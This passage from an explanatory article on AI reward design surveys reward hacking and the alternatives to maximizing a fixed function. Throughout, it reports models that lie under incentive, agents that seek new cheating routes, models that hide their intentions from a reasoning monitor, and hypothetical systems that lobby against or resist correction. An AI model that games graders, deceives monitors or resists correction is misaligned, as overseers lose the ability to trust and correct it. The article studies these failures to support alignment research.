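The larger penalty discourages more lies, but those hardest to detect still gain reward on average. The larger penalty also increases the benefit of hiding a lie. Lowering the chance of being caught from 50 to 1 percent raises the expected reward by 4.9 points with the small penalty and by 49 with the large one.

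*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) observes that training pushes a model toward deception if the reward model scores undetected deception higher than honesty, and toward honesty otherwise.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests eighteen models that have an incentive to mislead customers about what the customers are entitled to. It first checks that each model knows the right answer, so that an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie. Training for honesty significantly lowered the rate of deception. But fine-tuning on deception grades did not measurably change how often a model lied when it had an incentive, and in control conversations the lies that remained were more successful. This is a small example of the danger in the table.

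Developers can also make cheating harder to hide. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes training tasks whose graders are tested against scripts written to cheat, each of which must score 0. In one task, an agent has to replace an old access key without opening certain protected files. The developers also check that repeated runs agree, probe what the agent can reach, and compare real runs with their records. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to claim things it can't support. Its experiments cover small models on a synthetic task, code and school mathematics, so the method may not carry over to open-ended work.

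These methods help when someone can establish the truth independently, for example by checking whether the agent opened a file. They help much less when a system explains why it recommended a plan, because the grader may have only the system's own account.

### A correct function and the system it trains

Even a perfect reward function with a perfect lie detector might produce a system with a different goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward acts on a system by changing its parameters. A high reward makes the preceding behavior more likely, but reward doesn't have to become the trained system's goal. Similarly, training lowers a language model's loss without necessarily making low loss the model's goal.

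A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the system often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same score in training, and the system had learned to go to the end.

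Rare disasters are a harder case. As the partial-credit example showed, training barely affects behavior that the system almost never tries. If the system never starts a fire during training, an enormous penalty for fires has no effect on what it learns.

This objection is weaker for planners. The planner that moved a dot between two rooms calculated its cost every time it chose an action, so correcting the cost function would have changed its behavior immediately. But planners that look far ahead usually need a learned estimate of later costs, and that estimate can generalize badly too.

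If Turner is right that systems don't automatically pursue their reward, flawed reward functions are also less alarming, because a system won't automatically exploit a flaw as far as it can. But later snapshots from o3's training increasingly did what they expected the grader to reward. How closely a trained system pursues its reward seems to depend on the training, so a designer can't assume that it will exploit a flaw or that it won't.

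### Functions that people can correct

Silver and Sutton, the best-known defenders of reward functions, rely in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience" on rewards that the user's feedback adjusts, like the one in their Spanish example. They don't claim that anyone could write a perfect reward function at the first attempt. If a fitness program keeps sending its user out for walks at midnight and the user complains, the reward can give more weight to sleep.

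Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did great damage. A system that made paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise each other's goals when they see someone gaming those goals, and accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Their proposal resembles the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved could work, so it needs similar conditions, including a system that doesn't interfere with the updates.

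Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers a cost. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that predicts the results of its actions and looks for the plan with the lowest total of

built-in cost + learned cost.

The designers fix the built-in part of the cost and the system can't change it, so the system can't learn to pursue an easier goal. The built-in part might penalize damage or a low battery, and lower the cost when the system detects joy in nearby people, to encourage something like empathy. The learned part estimates future values of the built-in part. LeCun's design partly avoids Turner's objection because the system uses its cost to plan.

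Another advantage of an explicit reward function is that people can read it. Knox and colleagues needed only arithmetic to find that seven reward functions for driving scored crashing higher than staying parked. Nobody can yet check the values of a large neural network so directly. But a readable function helps only if someone thinks of the right case to test. The seven functions were published with the fault still in them, though their designers could have done the same arithmetic.

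### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes has criticized LeCun's plan and, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton's. He mainly argues that nobody knows how to write a function about the real world that gives good results when a very capable system maximizes it. He suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. For example, a system that ruthlessly maximizes how often a supervisor presses an "approve" button could kidnap the supervisor's children, even though the reward sounds like one for being helpful. LeCun's cost has a similar problem, since a system could increase the joy it perceives by drugging people, or perhaps by surrounding itself with pictures of smiling faces.

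In Byrnes's view, greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the program that scores plans follows its code, whatever the programmer meant. This is also the best answer to Davis. A machine can fully understand what admirable people would disapprove of and still choose its actions by another standard, so Davis's proposal needs a way to make the machine act on that understanding.

Byrnes agrees that while systems are weak, programmers who notice a bad reward function can switch the system off and change the code. A more capable system could foresee this. If its current function rewards paperclips, a correction would lead to fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to hide its plans or prevent the change. Byrnes compares this to taking an umbrella when it might rain, which requires foresight but no malice. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on people staying free to update the function,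 and a system that behaved this way would take away that freedom.

The argument applies only to a system that has long-term goals, understands its own situation well and is capable enough to resist correction. Silver and Sutton could answer that weaker systems will show the fault first, giving developers time to learn how to fix it. Byrnes doubts that developers would fix the cause rather than block one exploit after another. The record so far is mixed. Qwen's agents looked for new routes to the answers when developers blocked one, but the best models on Gray Swan's test now cheat in about 1 percent of runs. That low rate doesn't show what a system would do if it could stop developers from correcting it.

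Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. In his view, the human brain also learns from rewards, yet most people care about others for their own sake. He suspects that some of the brain's rewards depend on more than outward behavior, and he studies how compassion arises, hoping to design a reward with the same effect. He makes an exception for language models, arguing that they learned most of their behavior by imitating human writing. That exception gets weaker as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training.

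## Alternatives to maximizing a fixed function

Under direct specification, a machine treats a written function as exact, maximizes it as hard as it can and never changes it. Researchers have proposed alternatives to each of these behaviors.

### Treating the written function as evidence

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward function that penalizes each step and adds a penalty for crossing grass. The robot later meets a kind of ground the designer never saw. If it takes the function literally, it applies no extra penalty for crossing that ground. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot instead treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants. She chose the function because it worked in the places she had in mind, so it is weak evidence of what she wants elsewhere.

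Their formula makes a written function more likely if it leads to behavior the designer would truly want in the test environment:

probability of writing this function ∝ e^(β × true return of the behavior it produces in testing),

where β is higher for a more skilled designer. The robot works backward from the written function to a probability for each possible true reward. On paths and lawns, a reward that charges 10 for the new ground leads to the same behavior as one that charges nothing, so both remain as likely as they were at the start. The robot can be surer about grass, because a reward that ignored grass would have sent it across lawns during testing.

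Suppose the short route takes 5 steps and crosses the new ground, whose true cost is 0 or 10 with equal chance. The long route takes 8 steps. The short route's expected cost is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more cautious and had the robot plan for the worst case, which matters when the possible cost is smaller:

| Possible cost of the new ground | Short route, taken literally | Short route, expected | Short route, worst case | Long route |
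|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 0 or 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps containing lava, a terrain missing from the maps used to design the reward. The robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took its reward literally, even when it had only raw measurements of the ground and no label for lava. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

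The main objection is that worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, whereas most of the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty made the same mistake. And it can't recover the true reward unless the robot considers a reward close to it.

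### Learning the objective from people

In an assistance game, a person and a machine try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described such a game in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task in which the hidden reward is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

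Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Ana would like her kitchen rearranged, which would be worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. If it rearranges the kitchen without asking, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it tells her the plan and lets her stop it, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better by leaving the decision to Ana, even without a reward for obedience.

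This reason disappears when the robot is no longer uncertain. Suppose the robot watches Ana in the mornings to learn whether she prefers coffee or tea. It assumes that coffee drinkers go to the coffee machine 90 percent of the time and tea drinkers 10 percent. Each visit multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by nine, so three visits raise them from even to 729 to 1. But Ana uses the machine to heat water for tea. If the right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink is worth −1 and asking subtracts 0.01, then asking first is worth 0.99. Making coffee without asking has an expected value of about 0.976 after two visits and 0.997 after three, so after the third visit the robot stops asking and makes the wrong drink.

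The robot might still learn from seeing Ana pour the coffee away, if it can interpret that correctly. If it had started with a probability of zero for tea, no evidence could have raised that probability. Critics call the general problem "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer gains by letting them correct it, even if it has learned the wrong objective.

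Considering more possible goals makes it less likely that the true one is missing. Earlier experiments used about ten goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. But the machine also needs a correct account of how people act, which behavior alone can't supply. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes, as is usual, that both players know the starting probabilities, and notes that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two players learn over many rounds and the assistant never sees the person's preference, but the preference still comes from a fixed list. Byrnes's more basic doubt is that nobody knows how to find the part of a machine's learned model of the world that represents a person or their wishes.

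### Optimizing less

A flawed function does the most harm when a machine searches hard for its highest score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a quantilizer, which starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction, q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that each action in that fraction gets its original probability divided by q. With q at 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was originally.

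Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans with scores from 1 to 1,000, and the top score belongs to a catastrophic plan that exploits a mistake in the function.

| Choice | Average score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| One of the best half | 750.5 | 0.2% |
| One of the best tenth | 950.5 | 1% |
| The best plan | 1,000 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. The comparison depends on having a good heap, and the paper also raises the question of where a trusted range of actions would come from. The risk also grows with repetition. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 decisions is 63 percent.

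The limit that makes a quantilizer safer also makes it less capable. If people solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 1,000. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the method would likely reduce performance significantly and is probably not worthwhile. The right value of q is also unclear. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a system could adjust a similar threshold for itself.

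A related method lets the machine move away from trusted behavior only if the score justifies it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives the worst true reward a policy could have, given the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy. If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, the result is

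worst true reward = r × proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy reward²),

where D measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the reference. With r at 0.8, a policy with a proxy reward of 1 and a D of 2 has a worst case of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Another policy with a proxy reward of 2 and a D of 13 has a worst case of 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. A machine that maximizes the worst case chooses the first policy, despite its lower proxy reward. The designer has to know r, however, which means knowing something about the true reward.

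Side-effect penalties let the machine search as hard as before but charge it for changing things:

score = reward − λ × change compared with doing nothing.

One measure of change, which Turner helped to develop, is how much an action alters the machine's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by pushing a crate straight into place, which jams it in a corner, or 8 by taking a longer route that doesn't. Jamming the crate reduces the reward the robot could earn for moving it back, from 6 to 0. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, the direct route scores 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the longer route scores 8. The designer didn't have to anticipate jammed crates. But the formula also penalizes wanted changes, such as the large ones that come from curing a disease, and if λ is large enough, the highest-scoring plan is to do nothing.

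Developers can also shorten the period over which training optimizes. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training can reinforce writing easy tests, because they lead to a higher reward later. Short-horizon training credits each step only for its immediate score, which can include a supervisor's approval of that step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-horizon training prevented multi-step reward hacking, including in a coding task of this kind. However, it can't reinforce a good plan if the early steps help in ways the supervisor doesn't foresee.

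### Keeping the function open to correction

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed a reward meant to remove a machine's incentive to stop people from changing its function. The machine has a permanent outer function and a replaceable inner one, which authorized people can update through an input terminal. At each step the outer function gives the machine the inner function's reward. When people replace the inner function, it also adds a one-time balancing term:

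best expected return under the old function − best expected return under the new one.

Holtman's example is a machine that runs a car factory for 25 steps and builds ten cars at each step. It earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After step six, people decide they want electric cars and upload a function that gives −2 for a petrol car. The machine can delay this by building only nine petrol cars and spending the rest of its resources on lobbying. The table shows the undiscounted totals if each round of lobbying delays the update by one step.

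| Behavior | Total without the balancing term | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 310 | 500 |
| Lobbying once | 318 | 498 |
| Lobbying 19 times, so that the update comes too late | 462 | 462 |

With no lobbying, for example, the machine earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310, and the balancing term adds 19 × (20 − 10) = 190. The total is 500, the same as if it had made petrol cars throughout, so it gains nothing from delay. In Holtman's simulations, the machine never lobbied when it had the balancing term, but without it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect.

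Holtman proved that the machine always acts as though its current inner function will never change. It therefore doesn't resist an update, but it doesn't prepare for one either. For example, it might scrap its equipment for making electric cars the day before people ask for them. It might also dismantle the input terminal for spare parts, build other machines that have no terminal, or fail to protect the terminal from attackers. He notes that extra safeguards can reduce some of these risks, but others are much harder to deal with. The machine also won't stop people from uploading a worse function.

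The balancing term suits a machine that uses its reward function to plan. A trained language model usually has no reward function that people could replace while the model is in use, so developers correct it mainly by changing its instructions or retraining it.

### Stating the aim in words

Designers can also write rules or principles instead of a complete formula for good behavior. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that lists its possible actions, removes the illegal ones and picks the most profitable of the rest. Programmers hand-code the relevant laws, such as a ban on showing gambling ads to minors. As with a strict cost limit, no amount of profit can make up for breaking a rule. The design works only where someone can write an exact test for a violation.

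Developers of language models can state goals in ordinary sentences. The best-known example is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns to produce the improved versions. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score that reinforcement learning still maximizes.

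Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The code is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

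Scoring a violation as a failure may not be enough to prevent it, because graders miss some violations. Suppose a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, and the grader detects 90 percent of violations. If an undetected violation earns 1, and detected violations and honest failure both earn 0, breaking the rule earns 0.1 on average, which is more than honest failure earns. The developer therefore has to score detected violations below honest failure.

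A model can apply written principles to cases nobody listed, and people who can't read a formula can debate them. But a model can interpret a principle differently from the people who wrote it, and small changes in wording had a large effect on whether Astra used a chess engine. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated least on Gray Swan's test, both use written principles in training. They also use many other safety methods, so the result doesn't show how much the principles helped.

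### Designing a different kind of reward

Byrnes would keep the reward function but look for a new kind. He has called for a research field of reward function design because, by his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs about what the reward should be, and the rest explains how to maximize it.

Most rewards in AI depend on a system's outward behavior and its results. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts work differently, and uses fear of spiders to explain how. If an animal's brain produced a penalty only when a spider was in view, the animal could end the penalty by closing its eyes. In his account, the human brain also produces a penalty when a person only believes that a spider is nearby, because that thought resembles seeing one. In the same way, people can feel bad about a distant friend's suffering, or feel proud when they imagine a friend's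 approval. This could explain why someone might regret a lie that nobody will discover.

A similar reward for AI would have to depend partly on the system's internal activity. For example, the program that calculates the reward could apply a penalty when it detects a plan to deceive a user, even if the deception would leave no evidence. The danger is that training would teach the system to plan deception in a form the detector misses. Something like this has already happened with written reasoning, where models learned to hide their intentions from a monitor.

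Byrnes also suggests judging a plan partly by whether people stay in control throughout. A function that scores only the final outcome gives the same score to a plan that keeps people in control and one that locks them out for ten years and then returns control, if both end the same way. Adding a penalty for each step at which people lack control could separate the scores, but someone would still have to define control in a way that a program can calculate.

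Byrnes describes his account of the brain as hypotheses that need more experimental data, and he has no finished reward function. Human instincts are also an imperfect model, since people are often indifferent to strangers. Byrnes worries that an AI with a copy of these instincts might care about other AIs and not about people. Developers would probably have to find the right strength for each instinct by trial and error, and a setting that works in tests may fail in the real world.

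### What each approach removes and keeps

| Approach | What it removes from direct specification | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | the assumption that the written function is exact | a written function, and maximization under caution |
| Assistance games | the need to write the objective down in advance | one true objective, and maximization of its expected value |
| Quantilizers | the search for the highest score | the written function, used to rank actions |
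| Side-effect penalties | the freedom to change whatever the function leaves out | maximization of a written function with an extra term |
| Short-horizon training | optimization of distant results | a score for each step |
| Holtman's replaceable function | the permanence of the function, and most of the incentive to protect it | maximization of whichever function is installed |
| Written principles | the formula as the statement of the goal | numerical scores in training |
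| Byrnes's reward design | the reliance on outward behavior | a reward function, and a system that learns from it |
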